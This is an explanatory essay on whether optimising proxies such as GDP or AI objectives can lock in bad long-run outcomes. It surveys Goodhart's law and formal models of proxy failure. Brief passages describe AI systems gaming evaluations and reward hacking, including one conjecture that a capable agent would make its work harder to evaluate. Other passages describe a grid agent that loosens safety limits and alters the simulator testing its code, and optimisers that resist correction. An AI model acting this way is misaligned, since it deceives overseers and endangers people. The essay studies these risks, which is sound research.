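# Whether optimising proxies for value can lock the long-run future into suboptimal outcomes

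## What the question asks

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that people care about but cannot easily measure. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, is probably the best-known example. Governments want their citizens to live well but cannot measure that directly, so they use GDP as a guide. Economists have worried for decades about what happens when a proxy diverges from what it stands for. More recently, philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether a society, or a powerful AI system, that pursues a proxy hard enough could end up permanently in a future much worse than one it could have had.

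Statisticians built GDP to track the size of the economy, not to measure how well people live. But it has "slowly become a proxy for overall societal well-being", in the words of *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report to the UN Secretary-General by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, told Congress in 1934 that one could scarcely infer a nation's welfare from its national income. Governments still watch GDP more closely than any other number, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*.

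What Kuznets called welfare is one version of true value, meaning what actually matters in an outcome, whether or not anyone can measure it or write it down. GDP can diverge from true value in ordinary life, as in an example Charles and David Goodhart gave in The Spectator in 2024. Suppose someone in middle age gives up full-time work to care for an ageing parent or other relative who would otherwise move into a care home. GDP falls because the economy loses some of the carer's work and the care home fees, but the relative is usually much happier at home, and the state may save around £50,000 a year.

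### Why anyone steers by a proxy

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth considers why we use proxies even though they plainly differ from what we value. We care about education but measure test scores, and we care about health but count steps, because the real thing is hard or impossible to measure. A less obvious difficulty is working out what really matters and how much of one good thing is worth giving up for another, which often can't be settled with any amount of work. Where a government could overcome both difficulties and pursue true value directly, it should do so only if the resources required are worth less than the value it would lose by following the proxy.

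A rough proxy can also work well for a long time. Neth describes a proxy as "locally valid" when, near the present situation, raising the proxy also raises true value. GDP has a good record by this standard. The Expert Group credits growth with funding health systems and schools, and indirectly with longer lives and lower infant mortality.

GDP is also convenient. Allin, Coyle and Jackson, in *Moving beyond GDP is key to tackling a world in crisis*, note the appeal of a single headline figure that people can seemingly compare across years and countries. The Expert Group proposes replacing it with a dashboard of 31 indicators, but a minister who receives 31 numbers still has to decide whether a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. The Group recognises this difficulty and also recommends developing a few headline indicators. So even GDP's critics want a measure simple enough to guide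 policy, and that measure will also be a proxy.

### What happens to a measure under pressure

How much a proxy's flaws matter depends on how people use it. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for outcomes that score high on its objective. An office that only publishes GDP figures applies almost no pressure, while a government that promotes officials for good economic numbers, as China did for decades, applies a great deal.

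Song and Xiong (2024), in *The Mandarin Model of Growth*, built a model of that system and fitted it to Chinese data. They estimate that output grew by 9.5% a year between 1993 and 2007, and that it would have grown by 4.9% without the career incentives of local leaders. But in the same model, local leaders build more infrastructure than is good for households, so output is higher and consumption lower than in the best possible arrangement. The system may therefore have reduced welfare while it increased output. Song and Xiong call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, and that caution seems right because the result comes from a model rather than from direct measurement of how people lived.

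Officials can also raise the number without producing anything. In *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018) compared the growth that Chinese local governments reported with their targets. Prefectures just met or just beat their target about five times as often as they just missed it. A last-minute burst of real spending could explain some of that difference, but honest bookkeeping is unlikely to produce such a large jump exactly at the target. In *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?*, the journalist Alcott Wei (2026) reported a cruder case that Beijing had publicised as a warning. The city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan (about US$416 million). It put prices on 15 plots of land that it had given to state-owned companies for free, booked the companies' payments as income, and returned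 the money to them as "compensation". One plot went through as many as 18 transactions.

This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. In *Whither Now?* (1997), a memoir of his career, he recalls that the Bank of England asked him at the end of the 1960s to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. If it was, the Bank could control the growth of money through interest rates alone. His estimates suggested a fairly stable relationship, and the Bank used them as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. By Goodhart's account, the new policy had changed the behaviour that his equation described. Banks were now free to compete and had started to offer much better interest on deposits, so people held far more money than the equation implied.

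Goodhart was intrigued by the pattern abroad. Such equations performed poorly in most developed countries in those years, but the one that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to watch. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* reports a later comparison by Andersen, which also found that targeted measures of money behaved differently from untargeted ones. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart jokingly stated the pattern as a law: any regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry that a central banking blog reposted in 2018, he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The best-known version is Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases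 to be a good measure".

In both wordings, Goodhart's law says only that a measure stops being informative, not that anything gets worse, though people tend to read more into it. If every school coached for an exam and pupils learned exactly as much as before, the exam would illustrate Goodhart's law, and the only harm would be the wasted hours. Proxy failure is the stronger claim that pursuing the proxy makes things worse by the standard of true value. It needs its own argument, which the formal models in the next section are meant to provide.

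### Three ways to end up in the wrong place

People often run together three failures that have different causes and different cures. Some made-up numbers help to keep them apart.

Suppose a country could live in one of three ways. Its current way of life has a true value of 50 and a GDP of 100. An endless building boom would have a true value of 40 and a GDP of 150. A slower life, with shorter working hours and cleaner air, would have a true value of 90 and a GDP of 120, but the country could reach it only through a decade of upheaval with a true value of 30.

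A government that perfectly maximises GDP chooses the building boom and ends up at 40. The error is in its objective rather than its search, so cleverer planners would only have reached the same outcome sooner.

If the government instead pursues the right objective, true value itself, but takes only steps that make life better immediately, it will stay at 50, because one road leads down to 40 and the other to 30. The country is then at a local optimum, a state that no small change improves although a better state exists further away. Better statistics would not help, because the government already has the right objective. It would need to search more widely or accept temporary losses.

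Neither government has yet done lasting harm. If the next generation can judge the result poor and try something else, the country has lost some decades. If a constitution, a ruling party or a machine makes the present course impossible to change, the country is locked in. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some feature of the world (later sections refine the definition). It makes existing errors last longer but does not create them, so a country that locked in the slower life at 90 would lose little by it.

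That last possibility is why keeping everything open to revision is not obviously safe. A country free to move from 40 to 90 is also free to move back. Value drift is change in an agent's or a society's values that is not a response to better reasons or evidence. Propaganda, fashion or forgetting might cause it. Much of the disagreement about the long-run future is between people who think drift is the greater danger, and so want to fix a good objective in place while there is one, and people who are more worried about a bad objective and so want the future left open.

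### From a spoiled measure to a spoiled future

Goodhart's remark was about central banks, which can drop a bad target and have done so. Two later groups of writers turned it into a worry about the far future.

AI researchers arrived at this question because they have to give a system some objective, and the objectives they can write down are proxies. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when the proxy is optimised. They argue that the importance of such effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which makes AI an especially critical case. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" for society, in which machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can easily measure,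 at the expense of what they cannot. For a while, people would notice the problems and repair the proxies. Eventually the arrangement would become too complicated for human reasoning to repair, and millions of optimisers pursuing their simple goals would resist large-scale attempts to fix it.

Philosophers who study the long-run future started instead from the question of what humanity should aim for. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill observes that from Plato's *Republic* onwards people have described perfect societies that look quite dystopian to their descendants, and he expects our own ideals to look no better to ours. On this view, a blueprint for utopia is another proxy for value. Yet he thinks that decisions made during the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, "could set the course of the future indefinitely". He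 suggests aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate stage at which society is already on course for a near-best future (one that achieves most of the value anyone could feasibly achieve), whatever that turns out to be. One feature he lists for viatopia is that it keeps a wide variety of futures possible.

Put together, these strands make an argument with four links:

1. The proxy diverges from true value.
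2. The search aims wrong or stops short. People or machines follow the proxy beyond the point where it helps, or they settle at a local optimum.
3. The error becomes permanent.
4. The loss is large, compared with the best future that was within reach.

One can reasonably accept some of these claims and reject others, because they rest on different kinds of evidence. Decades of economic data support the first. The third is a forecast about institutions and technologies, many of which do not exist yet. The fourth depends partly on the ethical question of how much a future would be worth if it got most things right and one thing wrong. Value fragility is the claim that such a future would be worth very little.

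The case of GDP supports the first link but casts doubt on the third. Allin and colleagues say that GDP's authority has led to "path dependence", where early choices go on shaping what is possible later, and to forms of social lock-in. But they describe these as difficult to undo without significant effort, not as permanent. The United Nations (2026) announced that its member states would discuss the Expert Group's indicators in the General Assembly. In China, Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026) describes a six-month Party campaign against the thinking that leads officials into vanity projects and hidden risks, and reports Xi Jinping's call for better ways of assessing officials. Either effort may change little, since GDP has kept its authority despite Kuznets's warning in 1934, and the Party campaign may not change how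 officials are promoted. But people who can see that a measure is failing and argue publicly about its replacement are still able to revise it.

Other combinations are just as coherent. A country may lose nothing by always driving on the same side of the road, so permanence alone does not make a loss large. A person might accept the first link but reject the second because they think people usually notice a failing proxy in time. Someone else might expect a vast and permanent loss from value drift, with no proxy involved. Christiano's scenario has drawn this more selective kind of doubt. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* finds no clear reason to think the slow slide is likely enough to be worth worrying about, but does not claim that any of its three objections is decisive.

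The conclusion requires all four links to hold. Someone who gives each link a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 66% chance. At 50% for each link, the figure drops to about 6%. The estimates are conditional because the links may not be independent. If Christiano is right, the optimisation pressure that pulls a proxy away from true value also creates powerful interests in keeping the proxy, so errors become harder to reverse in the cases where reversing them would matter most.

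## How maximising a partial measure sacrifices what it leaves out

Maximising a measure that leaves out something valuable can reduce that thing, not merely fail to improve it. If a city judges its schools by exam results alone, a school trying to raise its results will spend more time and money on exam preparation. It can take these most easily from activities nobody measures, such as music, sport or unhurried conversations about books.

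Economists have had a theory of this since at least 1991, when Holmström and Milgrom published *Multitask principal–agent analyses*, on how to pay people whose jobs have several tasks or dimensions. Their core result is that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. They used the controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores as an illustration. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

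### A world with a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They had in mind a person who can change the world only through a robot, and who cannot list for the robot everything that matters. As Neth points out, the same model fits a ministry or a university department. It has five parts:

- The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. One number might stand for people's health and another for the beauty of the landscape.
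- Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take.
- Each state has a cost, and only states within a fixed budget are feasible. More of any feature always costs more.
- True value depends on all the features. More of any one of them is better if the others stay the same.
- The proxy depends on only some of the features, and its score rises whenever one of those features rises.

Cost, true value and the proxy score are all continuous, so they change without sudden jumps. An optimiser moves the world from one feasible state to another so that the proxy score approaches the highest score the budget allows. The model does not specify the optimiser's route or speed.

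Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement alone. In the simulation, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It ends below its starting point whichever two features go into the proxy.

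The best the designers could do is 5 of each of the four features, for a total of 20. If no feature can fall below zero, a system that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or community well-being, for a total of 14.1. Adding diversity to the proxy would raise the total to 17.3 but still leave community well-being at zero. The higher total is a point in favour of broad measures like the Expert Group's dashboard of 31 indicators.

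### Why the omitted features hit the floor

That zero does not depend on the numbers in the example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its floor in that state. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimiser settled on a state in which some omitted feature, say clean air, was still above its floor.

1. Make the air slightly dirtier, but keep it above the floor. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy ignores clean air.
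2. The new state costs less, because less of any feature always costs less. Some of the budget is now free.
3. Spend it on a small increase in a feature that the proxy includes. Cost changes without jumps, so some increase is small enough to fit.
4. The proxy score is now higher than in the state where the optimiser supposedly settled.

The optimiser cannot settle in any state where an omitted feature is above its floor, because another feasible state has a higher score.

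The proof holds regardless of how much clean air matters or how little the optimiser gains by giving it up. A process that puts no weight on clean air will give up a great deal of it for a tiny increase in output.

Neth notes that the proof also applies to proxies that nobody values for their own sake. Suppose people care only about learning, and a school tracks exam scores because scores and learning usually go together. If the two compete for the same budget, maximising scores still reduces learning to its minimum. He suggests this explains why correlations that hold in ordinary circumstances disappear under optimisation pressure.

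### Happiness and beauty

Neth gives a simple example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and a state is feasible only if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the 20 as the one before. True value is x + y, but the proxy is x alone because beauty is hard to measure.

The best feasible state splits the budget evenly. Then 2^x and 2^y are both 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and true value is about 6.64. But the proxy is highest when there is no beauty. In that case 2^y is 1, which leaves 19 for 2^x, so happiness and true value are both about 4.25.

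Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6. One possible route uses up the spare budget first and then trades beauty away:

| Stage | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare budget spent | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty gone | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units gone | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Highest proxy score | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

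Happiness, the proxy, rises at every stage, but true value peaks early. The first unit of beauty given up adds 0.42 units of happiness, the second adds 0.17 and the last adds only 0.08. Maximising happiness alone leads to all of these trades, even though anyone who cared about both would refuse them.

Now suppose the world starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4. The endpoint is the same, so maximising the proxy raises true value to 4.25. This is slightly better than doing nothing, but still far short of the 6.64 the world could have had.

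### When the sacrifice is a loss

Minimising everything that the proxy omits can be the right thing to do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth describes a case. Suppose the budget for happiness (x) and beauty (y) is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of beauty uses as much of the budget as a unit of happiness and is always worth twice as much, so the best plan is to devote the whole budget to beauty, which is also what maximising the proxy does.

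To show that this sacrifice causes harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For every level of true value, the set of states that reach that level and fit the budget, ignoring the floors, must be bounded and include its own edge. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the budget or bring true value below a given level. The condition tends to hold when returns diminish, so that each further unit of a feature adds less true value for the budget it uses.

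Under Compactness, maximising a partial proxy eventually takes true value down to any given level, however low, or below it, provided the floor under an omitted feature is low enough. In the happiness-and-beauty world, happiness can never exceed 4.32, however little beauty remains, because any more happiness would break the budget by itself. So once the floor under beauty is well below zero, true value falls by almost exactly as much as beauty does. With a floor of −5, true value ends at −0.68, and with a floor of −100, it ends at about −96.

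Neth first objects that this guarantee applies only if the omitted features have low enough floors, and perhaps they do not. Compactness holds in the happiness-and-beauty world, yet optimising the proxy from (2, 2) improves the outcome because beauty cannot fall below zero. Compactness alone therefore does not show that proxy failure will happen in any particular case.

Neth's other objection is that Compactness excludes reasonable views about value. Suppose there is a limit to how bad things can get. Every feasible state then reaches at least that limit, and the set of these states is unbounded, because with the floors ignored it is always feasible to have less. Compactness therefore fails. Neth shows that this is unrelated to whether the proxy is harmful by rescaling x + y to lie between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)). The ranking of states does not change, and maximising happiness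 still leads to the same inferior corner. Compactness holds only before the rescaling, so it cannot explain the inferior outcome.

### Two conditions about balance

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions about how much the omitted features matter. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true value. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features on their floors, so it cannot lead to any of these states if Minimal Balance holds.

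He defends the condition by comparing the features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy is the deal that some of them would make in the others' absence, and a good settlement would hardly leave every absent party with nothing.

Almost every policy falls short of the best possible world, so that alone is a mild complaint. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes the world worse than it was at the start. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that any feasible state with that feature on its floor would be worse than today. It holds at (3, 3), because today is worth 6 and no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where today is worth only 4.

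Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. At first its research improves. But because its members have limited time, they stop caring whether their papers are significant or original and publish many variations on the same paper. Many more papers might make up for a small drop in significance, but once significance is minimal, no number of papers can.

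The two conditions also require less of a theory of value than Compactness does. Compactness treats true value as a quantity on a scale like temperature, where only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from worse to better, which can be incomplete, and Minimal Balance needs only a fact about which states are best. So someone who doubts that beauty or justice can be measured in numbers can still accept the argument.

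The argument, however, depends mostly on Actual Balance, which is only one short step from the conclusion. In its favour, this premise requires only one omitted feature to be vital, and a target like GDP omits many. But "vital" is a high standard, since it means that no feasible gain in anything else could compensate for having the minimum of that feature. A country with no safe drinking water would surely be worse than the present one, however large its economy, but the same might not be true of a country with no brass bands.

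### How much is lost, and compared with what

Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the true value of the best feasible state minus the true value of the state that maximises the proxy. Actual proxy loss uses the status quo in place of the best feasible state. In the happiness-and-beauty world, the ideal loss is about 2.40 wherever the world starts. The actual loss is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, starting from (2, 2). The ideal loss is never smaller than the actual loss, because the status quo cannot be better than the best feasible state. The ideal loss is also the most value that a planner should give up to pursue true value directly.

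Economic growth can turn an actual loss into a gain while increasing the ideal loss. Neth keeps the budget fixed, but suppose it grows from 20 to 100 while the world still starts at (3, 3). Maximising happiness now leads to a true value of 6.63, above the original 6. Actual Balance no longer holds, and the earlier actual loss of 1.75 becomes a gain of 0.63. But the true value of the best feasible state rises to 11.29, so the ideal loss almost doubles, to 4.66. People who compared that world with the past would see progress, but they could not tell from the comparison how much they were missing. The ideal loss is more informative about the long-run future, where the budget may grow enormously, but it is also much harder to observe because nobody has lived in the best feasible state.

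The size of either loss depends on the scale used to measure value. When Neth's formula maps true value into the range from 0 to 1, the drop from 6 to 4.25 becomes a drop from 0.998 to 0.986. The ranking is the same, but the loss looks trivial. The Balance conditions can therefore establish that a proxy leads to a worse outcome, but whether that outcome is much worse depends on an ethical view that the model takes as given.

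### What the model assumes

The convergence theorem relies heavily on the assumption that reducing any feature always frees up some of the budget. But good things often support one another. A government that cared only about GDP would still want healthy workers, so it would have a reason to stop well short of minimising health.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an AI system that divides its effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. If effort on a measured dimension also improves an unmeasured one, the system neglects the unmeasured one less. Some neglect remains as long as some unmeasured dimensions are only imperfectly correlated with the measured ones. By this reasoning, the health of working-age people might do reasonably well under a GDP maximiser, while the health of the very old would be more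 exposed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume an optimiser that gives no weight to true value. Few officials or teachers are like that. Wang and Huang let the agent put some weight on the real goal and the rest on the evaluation, and find that unmeasured dimensions then get too little effort, but not necessarily none. In the happiness-and-beauty world, for example, an agent that puts half its weight on happiness alone and half on true value ends at 6.47, just below the best possible 6.64. With nine-tenths of the weight on happiness alone, it ends at 5.05. Beauty disappears only when that share reaches about 95%.

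The same arithmetic applies to a proxy that includes every feature but weights them wrongly. Counting happiness double leads to 6.47, and counting it ten times leads to 5.05. In this world, a badly weighted proxy usually does less harm than one that leaves beauty out. It does as much harm only when it counts happiness at least 19 times as heavily.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a proxy that includes every feature people care about can lead to a bad outcome. Maximising a proxy that rises with every such feature leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no feature can increase unless another decreases. But for any point on the frontier, however bad, some proxy of this kind leads there. The paper gives the example of a restaurant run by an AI agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer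 satisfaction. With the wrong weights, the agent buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction entirely. The proof does not show that anyone is likely to end up with a proxy that leads to a bad point.

The results also concern the long run, but the model doesn't specify how long that is. A proxy might do good for a century before the trades turned bad, and people who noticed the change could stop in time. Neth accepts this limit and says a short-run result would need stronger assumptions about the route the optimiser takes. He also shows that the results extend to cases of uncertainty if each number stands for the expected amount of a feature, although this version ignores any concern about how the features vary together.

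The model also has only one optimiser, and nobody responds to it. It leaves out rivals, officials who falsify figures as they did in Nanning, and interference from events such as earthquakes or elections. Such interference could keep the omitted features above their minimum values, though Neth thinks it unwise to count on that. Strategic behaviour could also make things worse. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial proof, that beyond some level of capability an agent would put part of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate.

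The model also has no lock-in. Whether a state is feasible depends on its features, not on how the world got there, so a planner who has reached (4.25, 0) and comes to care about beauty can go straight back to (3.32, 3.32). Real losses can be much harder to undo, as when a species dies out, but that permanence comes from biology, not from the use of a proxy. One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, in which the person gives the robot a new proxy at regular intervals, relies on this freedom to change course. They add that it works only if the robot does not hinder these updates.

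## How accurate a proxy must be and how hard it can be pushed

Every proxy contains some error, and hardly anyone optimises one to its limit. A planner therefore needs to know how much error is tolerable and how hard they can optimise a proxy before doing so causes harm. Both depend more on how large the rare errors are, and whether they occur in bad states of the world, than on the size of the typical error.

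### Lucky scores

Suppose a foundation scores thousands of grant applications and funds the one with the highest score. Each score is the project's true value plus an independent random error, and value and error both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because value and error vary equally, each accounts, on average, for half of a high score. A project that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. A foundation that took the top score at face value would overestimate that project's value on average, but it would still have chosen the project with the highest expected value, because expected value always rises with the score.

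This stops being true if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme errors are far more common than a bell curve implies. The Cauchy distribution is a standard example. Here true value stays normal and only the errors change:

| Score | Expected true value with normal errors | Expected true value with Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

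A project truly worth 20 is next to impossible in this example, but about one Cauchy error in 60 is above 20. A score of 100 is therefore almost certainly the result of an enormous error. The project is about average, so the foundation would have done about as well by choosing at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when selecting harder on a proxy becomes useless or harmful. They keep only the top fraction of options by proxy score, shrink that fraction, and check how well the proxy correlates with true value among the options that remain. Further selection is useless under the "weak" form of Goodhart's law, where the correlation falls to zero, and harmful under the "strong" form, where it becomes negative.

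With normal errors they find only a very weak effect, because the correlation fades extremely slowly. If true value has a ceiling and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, true value rises to a plateau. With power-law errors, which have a heavier tail still, it rises and then drops sharply to what the planner would have got with no selection. But if true value has a heavier tail than the errors, extreme scores become an excellent guide to it. So if the best projects are hundreds of times better than average, an extreme score may well be accurate.

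Even a very accurate proxy supports little selection if its errors are heavy-tailed. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, a proxy that correlates with true value at 0.9 is safe for picking the top half of the options, but no smaller share. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Their formula for normal errors allows far more selection, and a correlation of 0.99 would support picking roughly one option in 50 billion. The rule of thumb is also too strict in some heavy-tailed cases. In one of their examples, where value and errors both follow power laws, selection becomes harmful at about one option in 4 million, but the rule would put that point near one in 256.

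### When the errors favour bad options

The results so far assume that the proxy's errors are independent of true value, and in the worst case true value returns to its average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. It adds a "benign" case, in which the proxy becomes uninformative among the top scorers but true value still rises to its maximum. This happens when value and errors are normally distributed, even if they are correlated, provided that value varies more than the errors do.

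Without that proviso, raising the proxy can lower expected true value. Suppose true value has a variance of 1, the errors have a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so large positive errors tend to go with low value. Each extra point on the proxy then lowers expected true value by a quarter of a point. An exam would behave like this if the pupils who crammed hardest gained the most marks and learned the least.

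Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mostly where true value is low, so selection drives true value down to its minimum. They call only this outcome "strong", so a fall back to the average counts as weak under their newer definition, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call it strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's 2024 paper gives a worse example, in which true value falls without limit. The errors in that example average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, so someone who knew only those two facts would have no warning of the fall.

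El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm with one adjustable setting. The designers' measure of user satisfaction underestimates how addictive the content is, but it still correlates with real satisfaction at 0.8. Out of 100,000 random settings, the best one for users scored 56,539 on real satisfaction, while the one the measure ranked highest scored 986. They don't present this toy model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that a measure can correlate fairly well with real satisfaction and still rank a very poor setting highest.

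### One wrong state

Cross and colleagues, whose result on badly weighted features appeared in the last section, also consider proxies that are exactly right about almost every state of the world. They define an optimiser as any process that starts with a probability for each state and shifts those probabilities towards states that score well on its target. The process must meet four conditions:

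- With no optimising power, it changes nothing.
- More power never lowers the expected score.
- As power grows without limit, the probability of landing on a state that scores close to the maximum approaches 1.
- The expected score also approaches the maximum.

The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × score), where k is its power, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. A proxy is "catastrophic" if expected true value falls to that of the worst state as the optimiser's power grows without limit, whichever optimiser is used and whatever the starting probabilities.

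Suppose there are finitely many states, people rate each one from 0 to 1, and testing guarantees only that the proxy differs from these ratings in at most a certain share of states. Suppose also that people rate no state 1 and do not rate every state the same. If the permitted share allows even one wrong state, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test. For example, the proxy could match the human ratings everywhere except at the worst state, which it rates 1. Every optimiser of that proxy will then end up at the worst state.

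Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where two trains are approaching and an AI agent controls two switches:

| What the trains do | Human rating | Agent's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

An agent that set the switches at random would cause a crash a quarter of the time. A Boltzmann optimiser would cause one about 70% of the time with k = 10 and about 99% with k = 50. Twenty switches have more than a million combinations, so testing would need to guarantee an error rate below one in a million.

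People are safer from catastrophic proxies when they rate more states as perfect. If they rate some states as perfect and use at least three different ratings overall, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state as well as the bad one. So if a tenth of all states are perfect, a proxy that is wrong about at most a tenth of all states cannot be catastrophic in this strict sense, though some optimisers might still reach a bad state.

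The problem is worse in a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Here testing guarantees that the proxy is rarely wrong by more than some tolerance. However small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions, some catastrophic proxy still passes. It closely follows the human ratings nearly everywhere but gives very high scores to the worst state and those near it, and this region can always be made small enough to satisfy the test.

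These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues call their spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural proxies which pass a strict test will serve people well. Estimating the danger requires knowing how likely training is to yield each possible proxy. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that training favours simple proxies, but changing the definition of simplicity can then make a given proxy as likely or unlikely as one likes. Their result on weighted features is also milder than it may sound, because a proxy that includes every feature can lead to the worst feasible state only if the set of feasible states has a peculiar shape.

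A proxy that is accurate everywhere is much safer to optimise than one that is accurate nearly everywhere. If no state's score is off by more than 0.05, the top-scoring state is within 0.1 of the best available, however hard anyone optimises, because at worst the proxy underrates the best state by 0.05 and overrates the chosen one by 0.05. Sampling alone cannot establish that a proxy is this accurate, because a sample can miss a narrow range of states that the proxy greatly overrates, which an optimiser powerful enough to search everywhere would find.

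### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make its objective safe. They assume that the objective rewards only outcomes, not how the agent achieves them, and that the designer sets this objective permanently before the agent learns about its environment.

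They set the bar for catastrophe by comparing a robot that takes random actions with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective. The first falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second might rearrange the whole world to satisfy its objective. An outcome is catastrophic if it is worse than a safety threshold somewhere between these two results, so in this model catastrophe comes from competence. In their example, an agent runs the software for an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator that tests its code, and the risk of a huge blackout grows.

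Their main theorem puts a floor under the number of bits of information about true value that a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the value an arbitrary objective would deliver, and it grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The division by p is needed because a safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, in which case the designer needs a long contingency plan.

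A designer only has to identify some safe outcome, which takes about ten bits if one outcome in a thousand is safe. Describing outcomes in full would be hopeless. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Suppose instead that the designer only identifies safe outcomes, the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective would deliver 0.001, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The minimum information needed is then about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not much data by the standards of AI training. This minimum becomes impractically large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, or individually almost never attainable. How rare they are is largely the question of value fragility, discussed in a later section.

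The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. In practice, someone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that most blackouts are. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with the same value. They argue that grouping would not lower the floor much, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are all attainable in the same circumstances.

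They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure does better than the best uninformed behaviour, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they really do. A crude objective can therefore be useful when an agent of limited ability pursues it, even if it would be disastrous when a much more capable agent does. The theorem does not specify the right level of pressure.

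### What experiments have found

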